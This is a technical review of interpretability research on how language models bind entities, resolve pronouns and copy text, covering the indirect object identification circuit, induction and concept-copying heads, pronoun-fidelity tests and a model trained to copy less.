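They tested nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In lists of 20 clauses, the copied position largely determined the answer near the beginning and end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers in Gemma 2 2B, one of the models they studied most closely. Many of the other answers came from clauses near the copied position, which suggests that the model had only a rough record of the position.

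The other two mechanisms helped most in the middle of the list. The reflexive mechanism was stronger when the answer came first in its clause, and the lexical mechanism was stronger when the answer came last. Both contributed when the answer was between two other entities. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found these patterns in all nine models on two tasks, and tested two of the models on eight more tasks.

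They also built a mathematical model that adds the three signals for each clause. The positional signal is a bell curve, so it also supports neighbouring clauses, while each of the other signals supports a single clause. The combined model's match to the language model's probabilities scored 0.95 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. A version that used only an exact position scored 0.44, lower than the 0.50 from giving every clause the same probability.

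That comparison makes the positional mechanism look weaker than it is. A version that used only position, modeled as a bell curve, scored between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on where the answer was in its clause. Approximate position therefore accounts for much of the choice, and the lexical and reflexive signals make it more precise.

With filler sentences between the clauses, Gemma 2 2B still used the same mechanisms, but the lexical one weakened as the text grew. At 10,000 tokens of filler, the positional signal had almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first clause. A late layer may therefore receive poorer information in a long text even if the layer itself works the same way.

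#### Where retrieval happens

Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers. The binding information that the model uses appears at the entity tokens in layers 12 to 19 for the positional and lexical mechanisms, and in layers 6 to 12 for the reflexive one. The reflexive mechanism probably starts earlier because the model first has to copy a pointer from the list to the word in the question.

Experiments that block attention support this explanation. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues blocked attention from the word in the question to its earlier occurrence and the token after that in layers 8 to 12, accuracy on questions that need the reflexive mechanism fell to 6%. On questions that can use the lexical mechanism, accuracy was still 90% when they blocked attention from the word in the question to every entity in the list at every layer, because the word itself already provided what the model needed.

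The information then moves to the final token. In layers 11 to 16, blocking the final token's attention to the word in the question reduced accuracy from 98% to 37%. By layers 16 to 18, the final token contains the information needed to find the answer.

A further test shows that the model goes from finding an entity to having an answer within one layer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the answer in the second text to "cod", a word that did not appear in the original text. Copying the final token's vector from the second text to the original at the last layer before retrieval did not make the model answer "cod", because the vector still contained a pointer and the original text had no "cod" for it to point to. Copying the vector one layer later did make the model answer "cod", because by then it contained the answer itself.

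### Assembling a reference and choosing a word

The results suggest a rough division of labour, although they come from different models and tasks. The depths below are approximate.

| Process | Model | Layers | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linking a mention to its antecedent | BERT, 12 layers | 5 | 40% |
| Linking a pronoun to its antecedent | Qwen3-1.7B, 28 layers | 13 | 50% |
| Grouping people for a plural pronoun | Qwen3-1.7B | 17 | 60% |
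| Collecting information at the final token | Gemma 2 2B, 26 layers | 16–18 | 60–70% |
| Retrieving the answer | Gemma 2 2B | From 19 | 75% |
| Selecting a pronoun | Qwen3-1.7B | 23 | Over 80% |

The stages can overlap, and a late head still needs information from the antecedent's position. In Qwen3-1.7B, for example, the selection heads in layer 23 attend directly to "Mary" and "sister" instead of receiving a choice already made in the middle layers. The late layers therefore help resolve the reference as well as produce the word.

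Reading a pronoun may also require fewer layers than predicting one. In "he waved at", L13H6 already links "he" to "John" when the model processes "he". The selection heads act at "at", where the model has to predict a new pronoun. An experiment that damages layer 23 and checks only whether the model predicts "them" could miss that the model still links "he" to "John".

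## Does picking the right name reuse the induction heads?

When GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", its induction heads help detect that "John" has appeared before. Later heads then steer attention away from "John" and copy "Mary" as the answer. This task, indirect object identification (IOI), therefore shares its earlier stage with induction and adds a later stage that chooses between the names. Some heads in the later stage also help continue repeated random sequences, so even that stage is not fully separate from induction.

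### The circuit on one sentence

GPT-2 small gives the correct name a higher logit than the other name in 99.3% of IOI prompts, and the average difference is 3.56. *Interpretability in the Wild* traces this to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. It works backwards from the logits with path patching, using replacement prompts with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so no name appears twice.

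The table shows the main heads and the token at which each group acts, with layers and heads numbered from 0.

| Token | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| "went" | Previous-token heads L2H2, L4H11 | Record that the previous token was "John" |
| Second "John" | Duplicate-token heads L0H1, L3H0 | Attend to the first "John" |
| Second "John" | Induction heads L5H5, L6H9 | Attend to "went", the token after the first "John" |
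| Final "to" | Inhibition heads L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | Attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Final "to" | Name movers L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Final "to" | Negative heads L10H7, L11H10 | Lower the logits of the names they attend to |

Three of the remaining heads are weaker versions of the duplicate-token and induction heads, and eight are backups that copy names mainly when the usual name movers fail.

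The inhibition heads work by changing the name movers' queries. When the researchers patched this connection, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". In the intact model, they put an average of 59% of their attention on the correct name. To check that name movers copy the names they attend to, the researchers passed each name's vector through a name mover's weights and then the unembedding. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

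The negative heads passed the same test with the sign reversed, so they push against the correct answer. The researchers speculated that this hedges the model's predictions. *Copy Suppression* (2023) gives a more specific account, in which these heads make a token less likely when earlier components predict it and it also appears in the text. In GPT-2 medium, the two heads that showed this most clearly were among the three that pushed hardest against the correct name in IOI.

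### What the induction heads contribute

The induction rule predicts "went" at the second "John" and "the" at the final "to". Neither is the answer, so the induction heads must contribute something else.

To find out what, the researchers first examined the output of the inhibition heads. It contained two kinds of information: which name was repeated, and where its first mention was. They separated these by copying the inhibition heads' output from altered prompts. For example, changing "Mary and John" to "John and Mary" reverses the position information but leaves "John" as the repeated name. The table gives the logit difference after each change:

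| Name information | Original position | Reversed position |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| From an unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing the position alone makes the model prefer the wrong name, while reversing the name alone does not. The results roughly follow a sum:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Here position and name are 1 if original and −1 if reversed, and name is 0 if it comes from an unrelated name.

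The researchers then patched the induction and duplicate-token heads together. Giving them altered position information had at least 88% of the effect of patching the inhibition heads directly, while giving them a different repeated name in the same position had less than 8% of that effect. These heads therefore pass on the position of the first "John" and very little about the name itself.

This test changed both groups at once, so it can't show how much of the information comes from the induction heads. Another experiment kept only the 26-head circuit and removed one group at a time. The logit difference was about 3 for the whole circuit, 0.97 without the four induction heads, and 0.60 without the three duplicate-token heads. Both groups therefore matter when the model's other heads can't compensate. Induction heads are not usually described as encoding positions, and the researchers did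 not work out how they do it.

Later work supports the connection between these heads. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) splits a model's weights into simpler components and finds that L8H6 receives information about repetition from L3H0 and L5H5. *Talking Heads* (2024) reports a similar chain in Pythia-160M, a different 12-layer model, from induction head L4H11 to inhibition head L6H6 to name mover L9H5.

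GPT-2 small's dependence on repetition also makes it easy to mislead. When the researchers added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names appeared twice, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in 23% of prompts, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned John a third time instead, the error rate was 0.4%. The extra sentence about Mary doesn't change who gave the drink, so the model was not relying only on the roles of the two people.

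### Are the later heads specific to names?

Most of the name movers also raise the right token's logit on random repeats, and the negative heads lower it. These are only direct effects, so they don't show that induction needs these heads.

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) found more evidence of sharing in GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers. They reproduced the IOI circuit and compared it with the circuit for the Colored Objects task. One prompt for that task lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and ends with a question about the pencil's colour.

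The circuits for both tasks begin with heads that detect a repeated word. In IOI, the repetition of "John" marks a name to avoid, while in Colored Objects the repetition of "pencil" marks the object whose colour the model should copy. "Content gatherer" heads in layers 11 to 13 carry this information to the final token, where many of the mover heads used in IOI copy the colour.

When Merullo and colleagues kept the most important 2% of heads for each task, the two circuits shared 25 of 32 heads, or 78%. A different threshold could change this figure, and they acknowledge that overlap is hard to measure. But the result makes it unlikely that the mover heads in GPT-2 medium specialise in names.

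The model answered only 49.6% of the Colored Objects questions correctly. Merullo and colleagues then forced three inhibition heads and a negative head to attend to the wrong colours, so that these heads could help suppress them. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours. This shows that inhibition heads can steer the same mover heads in a task with no people in it, but not that the model could reach that accuracy unaided, because the researchers had to specify which colours were wrong.

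Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, measured IOI and copying of random tokens in the same larger models. To cut IOI performance by 80%, Venkatesh had to ablate two heads in Pythia-1.4B and three in Pythia-6.9B, compared with 22 and 28 for copying. In each of three Qwen2.5 models, ablating one head was enough for IOI, while copying took between two and six.

These counts suggest that importance is distributed differently across heads in the two tasks, but they don't show which heads the tasks share. Venkatesh also chose the IOI heads using only 20 sentences. In two of the Qwen models, the critical head was in the first layer, and ablating that layer's attention block also destroyed almost all factual recall, so the damage may not have been specific to IOI. The copying test may also have been too insensitive. It detected no induction in Pythia-160M, but Wang removed 60% of the induction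 gain in that model by ablating five heads.

### When copying develops before suppression

Seeing how the two parts of the task developed requires looking at models during training. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) followed Pythia models through training and found a period when the models got worse at IOI but better at predicting text in general.

At step 2,000 of 143,000, Pythia-160M gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name in 31.7% of prompts, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The lowest rates for the 410M and 1B models were 29.3% and 36.3%. Nine other training runs of the 160M model also fell below 50%. At this stage, the 160M model's most probable next token was usually neither name, so the result only compares the two names' probabilities and doesn't show what the model would write.

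#### Heads that copy the wrong name

Dahiya and Blondin looked for attention heads that pushed the model towards the repeated name. They selected 21 in Pythia-160M, using different prompts from those in the final test. They then replaced each head's output at the final token with its average output on prompts where no name repeated. Averaging over many names avoided inserting a particular competing name.

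The replacement raised the logit difference by 0.804 in the 160M model, 0.285 in the 410M model and 0.381 in the 1B model. In a separately trained 160M model, the increase was 0.180. These heads had therefore been weakening the models' preference for the right name. As a control, Dahiya and Blondin tested 200 sets of other heads from the same layers of the official 160M model, chosen for similar attention and output. None came close to the effect of the selected heads, but in the separately trained model, the strongest control set had almost as large an effect as the selected heads.

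The heads could have been raising the repeated name's logit without copying the name from the text. To test this, Dahiya and Blondin replaced one name with another only in the information that the heads received from the first mention. The results are good evidence of copying. In the official 160M model, the original name's logit fell by 2.025 and the substitute's rose by 2.257. The other models showed smaller changes in the same directions.

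Dahiya and Blondin did not test how many of the copying heads were induction heads. But the 21 heads include L4H11 and L6H6, which *Talking Heads* identifies in Pythia-160M as an induction head and an inhibition head. If both studies used the same version of the model, L6H6 promoted the wrong name early in training and helped suppress it later. Dahiya and Blondin found that the 21 heads as a group also reversed their effect and eventually became useful.

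#### Transplanting the suppressing head

In each fully trained model, Dahiya and Blondin chose the head whose replacement most reduced the preference for the correct name. In the 160M model, this was L8H9, which directly lowers the repeated name's logit. At the final token, it puts 93% of its attention on the second mention of that name, up from less than 1% at step 2,000 of training.

They then put the finished head's parameters into the early model and let that model run normally. The logit difference became positive at all three sizes:

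| Model | Before transplant | After transplant | End of training | Share of the improvement recovered | Accuracy after transplant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | −0.753 | +0.849 | +3.790 | 35.3% | 68.7% |
| Pythia-410M | −0.702 | +1.876 | +3.093 | 67.9% | 89.3% |
| Pythia-1B | −0.543 | +0.984 | +3.226 | 40.5% | 81.0% |

The share recovered is the change caused by the transplant divided by the full change over the rest of training. For the 160M model, this is (0.849 + 0.753) / (3.790 + 0.753), or 35.3%.

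Transplanting eight randomly chosen heads instead recovered between −4.7% and 10.7%. Multiplying the early head's own output by 16 also helped little, raising accuracy in the 160M model only from 31.7% to 36.3%. The early head still had to learn where to attend and what to write, not just produce a stronger output.

Even so, the finished models don't depend entirely on this head. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced its output, the 160M model still preferred the correct name in 78% of prompts. In the 410M model, transplanting the suppressing head together with eight heads that promote the correct name recovered 88.1% of the improvement, so both copying and suppression contribute.

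#### Changing the second mention at different depths

Dahiya and Blondin also replaced the residual stream at the second "John" with the one from a prompt that had a third name there. Doing this in layers 3 to 5 of the official 160M model raised the logit difference by 0.953 at step 2,000 but lowered it by 4.123 at the end of training. The original information at that position was therefore harmful at step 2,000, but the model needed it by the end of training.

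They tested whether the choice of layers mattered in the separately trained 160M model, also at step 2,000:

| Layers replaced | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | +0.447 |
| 3–5 | +0.388 |
| 6–8 | +0.443 |
| 9–11 | +0.133 |

The effect is positive throughout the network but much smaller in the last three layers. An early replacement also reaches the later layers, so this pattern doesn't imply that the first nine layers contain three equally important mechanisms. A replacement in layers 9 to 11 should have less effect because heads at the final token could already have read the original information in earlier layers.

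The sweep also can't locate the suppression found in finished models. Dahiya and Blondin ran it at step 2,000, before this model's accuracy reached its lowest point at step 2,850, and did not repeat it after accuracy recovered.

### Solving the task without induction

Models can perform IOI without induction. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained very small models without MLP blocks on sequences such as "John Mary Mary", using six possible names. Each sequence was followed by a marker, after which the model had to predict the name that appeared only once, here "John".

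With one attention head in one layer, the model gave each of the two names a probability of about 50%. With two heads in the same layer, it was always right. This is possible because the repeated name is always in the third position, so the model can get the answer by addition and subtraction:

first name + second name − third name = name that appears once

For "John Mary Mary", the two mentions of "Mary" cancel out and leave "John". The model never has to check whether two tokens match.

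The trained model did something close to this. One head's output mostly supported both names, while the other's mostly raised the correct name and lowered the incorrect one. In simplified form, the two outputs add up as follows:

(correct + incorrect) + (correct − incorrect) = 2 × correct

This shortcut depends on the rigid format. A model with the same design but no information about position reached only about 70% accuracy. Ordinary sentences vary much more, so the result doesn't show that GPT-2 small could work without its induction heads. But it does mean that success at IOI is not evidence of induction unless researchers also examine how the model gets the answer.

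### The same two stages in larger models

Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, looked for a mechanism common to six models without identifying individual heads. The models were GPT-2 small, medium and large, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 32B. In each, Schiffman found the directions in the residual stream that varied most between prompts and most influenced the answer. A small set of these directions is a "core" if it can support the behaviour by itself and the behaviour fails without it.

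Removing the core at the final token alone left the behaviour mostly intact. Schiffman then looked for cores at two tokens, the second mention of the repeated name and the final token, and tested them on new sentences and names. The score below is 1 if the model reliably tells which of the two names is correct, 0.5 if it performs at chance and 0 if it reliably reverses them.

| Change | Score in the six models |
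|---|---|
| Keep only the two cores at these tokens | Above 0.99 |
| Reverse either core | Below 0.07 |
| Remove both cores | 0.53–0.69 |

Together, the two cores had between 16 and 143 dimensions, or 1.6% to 4.8% of the width of the residual stream. When Schiffman swapped the first core, a linear formula could predict 61% to 87% of the change in the second. This supports a two-stage process in which information about the repeated name helps determine the choice at the final token.

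The core at the repeated name was 25% to 50% of the way through the models, and the core at the final token was 72% to 88% of the way through. These depths are close to those of the heads that other researchers had found:

| Model | Induction heads | Inhibition heads | Name movers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 50–58% | 67–75% | 83–92% |
| GPT-2 medium | 42% | 54–58% | 67–83% |
| Pythia-160M | 42% | 58% | 83% |

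Schiffman did not test the cores on repeated random tokens, so the core at the repeated name could contain information that induction also uses, or information specific to choosing between names. Because a core is a set of directions rather than heads, finding similar cores in six models doesn't establish that all six use induction heads to detect the repetition.

Suppression can happen before the late layers. Most of the inhibition heads in the table are in the middle third of their model, and the suppressing head that Dahiya and Blondin transplanted in Pythia-410M is 54% of the way through. Copying the correct name happens later, mostly in the last third.

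## Can one behaviour be removed without the other?

Researchers have removed verbatim copying from language models while leaving translation almost intact, and have done the reverse. They have also found attention heads that some models need to choose the right pronoun. But no published study seems to have damaged a model's late layers and then tested both induction and coreference, so there is no direct evidence that either can be removed there without the other.

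### How to read a double dissociation

Suppose researchers ablate two groups of heads, X and Y, in the same model. These invented accuracies would form a double dissociation:

| Model | Random repeats | Choice between two pronouns |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 95% | 90% |
| Without X | 35% | 88% |
| Without Y | 93% | 55% |

On their own, the results for Y could just mean that pronoun choice is more fragile. Suppose the right token typically leads its rival by 6 logits on random repeats but only by 1 on pronouns, and that damage anywhere in the network shrinks every lead by 2. The model would still get the repeats right, with a lead of 4, but the wrong pronoun would now lead by 1, even though the damage was not specific to pronouns.

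The results for X rule out the explanation that pronoun choice is just more fragile than repetition, because damage that cut accuracy on repeats from 95% to 35% did not ruin pronoun choice.

The two accuracies also have different chance levels. Guessing between two pronouns gives 50%, so 55% is close to complete failure, whereas guessing on random repeats gives almost 0%. Researchers therefore can't directly compare the two drops in percentage points.

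Even a clear double dissociation doesn't show that the behaviours share nothing. X and Y could both depend on an earlier group of heads, and damaging that group would harm both behaviours. If researchers try hundreds of groups, some will also look specific by chance, so after choosing the two that fit best as X and Y, they need to test them on fresh prompts and compare them with random groups of the same size.

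Researchers used this method to study brain injuries before applying it to language models. People with deep dyslexia understand written words but may read "canary" aloud as "parrot", while people with surface dyslexia can't read a word without sounding it out. Psychologists have used the two conditions to argue that people read by two routes, one through whole words and one through letters and sounds. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for two similar routes in how language models copy text.

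### Copying tokens and copying words

A model that splits "windowpane" into "window", "p" and "ane" could copy it one token at a time, as an induction head does. It could also retrieve the whole word and then spell it out. Feucht and colleagues call the heads that do the first "token induction heads" and those that do the second "concept induction heads". I call them token-copying and concept-copying heads because this report uses "induction head" in a narrower sense.

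Each prompt used to find concept-copying heads began with random tokens followed by a name or phrase of several tokens, such as "waxwing", split into "w", "ax" and "wing". After a line break, the same random tokens appeared again, followed by "w". In a corrupted version, other tokens replaced everything before the line break, so there was nothing useful to copy.

They then took one head's output at the last random token before the second "w" and patched it into the corrupted run. A head that copies only the next token should help the model predict "w". If patching also makes "ax" more probable one position later, the head has probably carried over the whole word. The score is an average over 1,024 names and phrases:

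concept-copying score = P("ax" after patching the head) − P("ax" in the corrupted run)

For the token-copying score, they replaced the word with random tokens and measured the change in the probability of the very next token.

Single heads had tiny effects on whole words. In Llama-2-7b, the best concept-copying head raised the probability by 0.0011, and its score was about ten times the next highest. Copying a list of arbitrary tokens doesn't seem to explain these scores. When the prompts contained random tokens instead of words, the largest effect on the second token was at most a third as large in all four models.

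The two kinds of head also attend to different tokens. When the model is about to copy "windowpane", token-copying heads attend to "window" and concept-copying heads attend to "ane", by which point the model has processed the whole word. The rankings overlapped little, although a few heads did both kinds of copying.

Concept-copying heads were mostly in the early-to-middle layers, while token-copying heads were more scattered and more likely to be late. Wang, however, found few of the strongest induction heads in the last third of the layers. The difference may be partly due to method. Wang ranked heads by their attention, whereas Feucht and colleagues ranked them by their effect on the output, which can also pick out late heads that pass on an answer computed in earlier layers.

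#### What each ablation removes

The main tests used lists. A prompt gave ten French words, for example, followed by the English translations of the first nine, and the model had to supply the tenth. Other lists called for synonyms, antonyms, capital letters or an exact copy. Feucht and colleagues used 1,024 prompts per task and mean-ablated increasing numbers of heads from the top of each ranking. In Llama-2-7b, the results were:

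| Task | Without token-copying heads | Without concept-copying heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense tokens | Fails | Little change |
| Translation, synonyms and antonyms | Little change | Large drop |
| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |

This is a double dissociation, since one ablation ruins translation but not nonsense copying, and the other does the opposite. A difference in difficulty between the two tasks can't explain both results. English words can still be copied after either ablation because either route can copy them, so a test on repeated English text could miss serious damage to induction.

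The pattern was weaker in some of the other models. Llama-3-8b behaved much like Llama-2-7b, although capitalisation seemed to use both routes. In OLMo-2-7b, ablating concept-copying heads also damaged nonsense copying. In Pythia-6.9b, ablating token-copying heads damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation for the Pythia result, but suggest that the two kinds of copying may not have fully separated because the model was trained on only 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the others.

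Word length could also have produced the pattern, because nonsense items are single tokens and many words span several. When Feucht and colleagues controlled for length, the separation was weaker but still present for single-token words.

Removing 32 token-copying heads made the models paraphrase text they were asked to copy. Llama-2-7b changed "in many cases" to "many times" in a literary sentence and rearranged the rest. Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as a single line with the same purpose. These errors resemble the ones people make in deep dyslexia, but they are examples rather than measurements.

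Another experiment suggests that concept-copying heads carry meaning in a form that isn't tied to one language. Feucht and colleagues ran Llama-2-7b on a prompt for translating the Spanish word for "child" into Italian, and patched the outputs of its concept-copying heads into a prompt for translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model then produced the Chinese word for "child". Patching function-vector heads, which carry information about the task, instead changed the language of the answer but not its meaning.

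None of these tasks requires coreference. A model can translate "child" by retrieving one word's meaning, but to choose "him" for Peter it must work out which person the text is about. Concept-copying heads could help with this, since they might copy a name together with the facts attached to it. The closest test of this idea comes from work on pronoun fidelity, the ability to keep using the right pronoun for a person.

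### Binding, recency and stereotype

Trinley and colleagues tested three explanations of how models choose pronouns in RUFF texts such as the one about the technician and the customer. The model may retrieve the pronoun bound to the technician (binding), repeat the latest pronoun (recency), or follow the stereotype. They asked each question as multiple choice, with the options "he", "she" and "they", and compared the model's probabilities for those three words.

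#### The layer search

They looked for each mechanism with a method called boundless distributed alignment search. It learns a new set of axes for the residual stream and selects the axes that seem to carry the mechanism. The researchers then run the model on a base text and replace its values on those axes with values from a source text:

new vector = base text's values on the other axes + source text's values on the selected axes

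One base text uses "they" for the technician and "he" for the customer. The source text describes only a technician and uses "she". If the selected axes encode which pronoun refers to the technician, the swap should change the answer to "she". The score is the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer.

Trinley and colleagues trained the method on six models, generally at every second layer, and reported the best layer for each mechanism. The table gives the score in brackets.

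| Model | Number of layers | Binding | Stereotype | Recency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 8 (0.78) | 8 (0.74) | 8 (0.78) |
| OLMo-2-1B | 16 | 12 (0.78) | 2 (0.60) | 6 (0.78) |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32 | 14 (0.94) | 14 (0.67) | 16 (0.64) |
| OLMo-2-13B | 40 | 10 (0.62) | 10 (0.76) | 5 (0.72) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 10 (1.00) | 15 (0.90) | 10 (1.00) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 14 (0.74) | 7 (0.84) | 14 (0.76) |

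Only one of these 18 layers, the binding layer in OLMo-2-1B, is in the last third of its model. The others are around the middle or earlier. This counts against the idea that models work out the reference only in their late layers, though late heads could still use the information to predict a word.

The exact layers are uncertain. For binding, stereotype and recency in OLMo-2-7B, the main table lists layers 14, 14 and 16, a later table lists 8, 6 and 0, and the text lists 8, 0 and 6. Some layers for other models also differ between tables. I would trust the rough depth more than any particular layer number, except for OLMo-2-7B, where I would trust neither.

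#### Are the three mechanisms separate?

The search used mixed texts, in which two mechanisms can predict the same pronoun. Trinley and colleagues therefore built three datasets of 14,400 examples, each meant to isolate one mechanism, and retrained the method. The scores for the three mechanisms were often still close. On the texts meant to isolate binding, for example, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.93 for binding, 0.95 for recency and 1.00 for stereotype.

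Trinley and colleagues also froze the axes learned for each mechanism and tested them on all three datasets. Recency was most clearly separate from the other two mechanisms in Gemma-2-9B, where its axes scored 0.99 on the texts meant to isolate recency, 0.12 on those for binding and 0.00 on those for stereotype. Binding and stereotype tended to score high or low together, and the researchers conclude that these two mechanisms occupy overlapping parts of the residual stream.

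The evidence for a distinct binding mechanism is weak. On the texts meant to isolate binding, the binding axes did not score highest in any of the six models, and the recency axes scored highest in four. The design may partly explain this, because the source text about the technician contains only one pronoun, "she". Information about the latest pronoun in that text would therefore produce the same answer as information about binding.

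A further test asked how well the three mechanisms together predict what a model does. Trinley and colleagues gave each pronoun a score by adding a weight for every mechanism that predicts it:

score of "she" = binding weight, if binding predicts "she" + recency weight, if recency does + stereotype weight, if stereotype does

They converted the scores to probabilities and compared them with the actual probabilities in ten models. The similarity was between 0.915 and 0.995, where 1 is a perfect match. Leaving out binding made little difference, and for OLMo-2-13B it raised the similarity from 0.953 to 0.975. Leaving out both recency and stereotype usually lowered the similarity the most, from 0.915 to 0.700 for Qwen2.5-7B.

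A single mechanism often scored above 0.9, so these figures are less impressive than they look. They still suggest that the models rely more on shortcuts than on tracking who is who, at least in these texts.

### Removing the heads that copy pronouns

Trinley and colleagues borrowed the distinction between concept and token copying to find the components involved. They expected binding and stereotype to use concept copying, because both connect a pronoun to an occupation, and recency to use token copying. They found the heads with their own prompts, so these may not be the same heads that Feucht and colleagues found, even though they share names.

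The researchers swapped the order of the sentences about the technician and the customer, then patched each head's output at the final token from one order into the other. They measured the change in the log probability of the technician's pronoun for concept copying and of the customer's pronoun for token copying. They then zeroed the highest-ranked heads together on 50 new prompts for each kind of copying.

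The table gives accuracy before and after each ablation, and the change after zeroing the same number of random heads.

| Heads removed | Model | Number | Before | After | Change with random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept-copying | Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 1.00 | 0.96 | −0.04 |
| Concept-copying | OLMo-2-1B | 11 | 0.94 | 0.16 | −0.07 |
| Concept-copying | OLMo-2-7B | 11 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
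| Concept-copying | OLMo-2-13B | 16 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Concept-copying | Gemma-2-9B | 23 | 0.98 | 0.86 | −0.02 |
| Concept-copying | Qwen2.5-7B | 29 | 0.88 | 0.30 | −0.07 |
| Token-copying | Llama-3.1-8B | 21 | 0.48 | 0.76 | −0.04 |
| Token-copying | OLMo-2-1B | 72 | 0.80 | 0.44 | −0.22 |
| Token-copying | OLMo-2-7B | 41 | 0.34 | 0.08 | −0.01 |
| Token-copying | OLMo-2-13B | 61 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
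| Token-copying | Gemma-2-9B | 49 | 0.80 | 0.64 | −0.03 |
| Token-copying | Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 0.46 | 0.90 | −0.05 |

For the token-copying heads in Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B, the paper reports changes of +0.40 and −0.36, but the changes calculated from its accuracy pairs are +0.28 and −0.26. The pairs are the better guide because the reported changes should be calculated from them.

The clearest result is for OLMo-2-1B, where removing 11 concept-copying heads reduced correct answers from 47 out of 50 to 8. Guessing among three pronouns would give about 17, so the damaged model was usually choosing a wrong pronoun, perhaps the customer's, rather than guessing. Removing random heads did little harm, which is good evidence that the model needs these 11 heads for this task.

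In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, removing the chosen heads did no more harm than removing random ones. Trinley and colleagues think this model spreads concept copying over more heads. With only 50 prompts, small changes are unreliable. The drop from 0.68 to 0.64 in OLMo-2-13B is a difference of two prompts, and an accuracy near 0.5 has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

The prompts also seem to have been unusually easy. On a broader set of texts with one distractor, OLMo-2-1B was right 42.8% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 51.2%, far below their starting accuracies of 94% and 100% on these prompts. In the example that Trinley and colleagues print for concept copying, the technician is "he", which matches the stereotype. If many of the prompts were like this, a model could get them right from the stereotype, without using the text.

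#### Do the two kinds of copying compete?

Removing token-copying heads raised accuracy from 0.48 to 0.76 in Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing just one such head raised it from 0.46 to 0.90. Trinley and colleagues interpret this as competition, in which heads that repeat the latest pronoun normally outweigh the heads that retrieve the right one.

That would be an important result, but the example prompt printed for this test doesn't fit it well. The technician's sentence comes after the customer's, so the latest pronoun is also the correct one. Removing heads that repeat the latest pronoun should therefore lower accuracy on such a prompt.

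A related problem is that the method for choosing heads could miss relevant ones. A head that retrieved the technician's pronoun equally well in both orders would have almost the same output in each, so patching it would change little and its score would be near zero. The ablations show that several models depend on the chosen heads, but the labels "concept-copying" and "token-copying" are less well supported.

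The results also do not show a double dissociation, because Trinley and colleagues report results for each group of heads only on its own set of prompts. Repeating the latest pronoun is also different from induction. In the technician text, the induction rule predicts the technician's pronoun, while recency predicts the customer's. To learn whether the 11 heads in OLMo-2-1B are specific to pronouns, someone would have to remove them and test the model on a block of repeated random tokens.

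### Training a model to copy less

Ablation removes parts of a finished model. Şahin and colleagues instead reduced the incentive to copy during training by excluding 31.7% of the training tokens from the loss. By the end of training, the resulting model, HAPAX, had 66% lower accuracy on random repeats than the ordinary model.

HAPAX could still learn some copying from near matches, such as "National" with and without a leading space, which are different tokens. Şahin and colleagues therefore trained a stricter version that also excluded similar tokens. This removed 52.5% of the training tokens from the loss and lowered accuracy on random repeats by 89%.

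Şahin and colleagues also report that only one head in HAPAX reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8 at any point in training, compared with 12 of the 128 heads in the ordinary model. Concept-copying and function-vector heads still developed in HAPAX. HAPAX also translated single words slightly better than the ordinary model (6.1% against 4.3%), although both did poorly. This fits the finding that translation depends on a different route from copying nonsense.

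The stricter version had more trouble with tasks that require a new answer. It did worse than the ordinary model on 17 of the 24 tasks where the two clearly differed. Some of the ordinary model's advantage came from copying answers that appeared in a prompt's examples. When the researchers removed those prompts, the stricter version did better on 16 of 26.

These experiments show that a model can lose most of its exact copying and still learn other ways of using context. They provide only half of the evidence for a double dissociation, because there is no matching model that copies well but can't do the other tasks. They also can't show what an ordinary model relies on, since HAPAX could have developed an alternative during training.

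Şahin and colleagues did not test coreference, and the result is hard to predict. When "Peter" is reused after a new word, no earlier pair predicts it, so it still counts towards the loss and HAPAX is still trained to predict when a name is reused. In a repeated "that she", the "she" would not count. HAPAX might therefore keep track of people quite well, or it might lack a shortcut that ordinary models use for pronouns. Running RUFF on HAPAX and an ordinary model would be a straightforward test.

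### Are circuits specific to their tasks?

The dual-route copying results suggest that specialised heads are common, but other work has found that tasks share many components. After Merullo and colleagues reported a large overlap between the circuits for IOI and Colored Objects, other researchers found shared components in tasks such as continuing sequences and editing strings. They usually took this as evidence that the tasks use the same algorithm. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, point out that tasks could also share components because the model needs them for everything.

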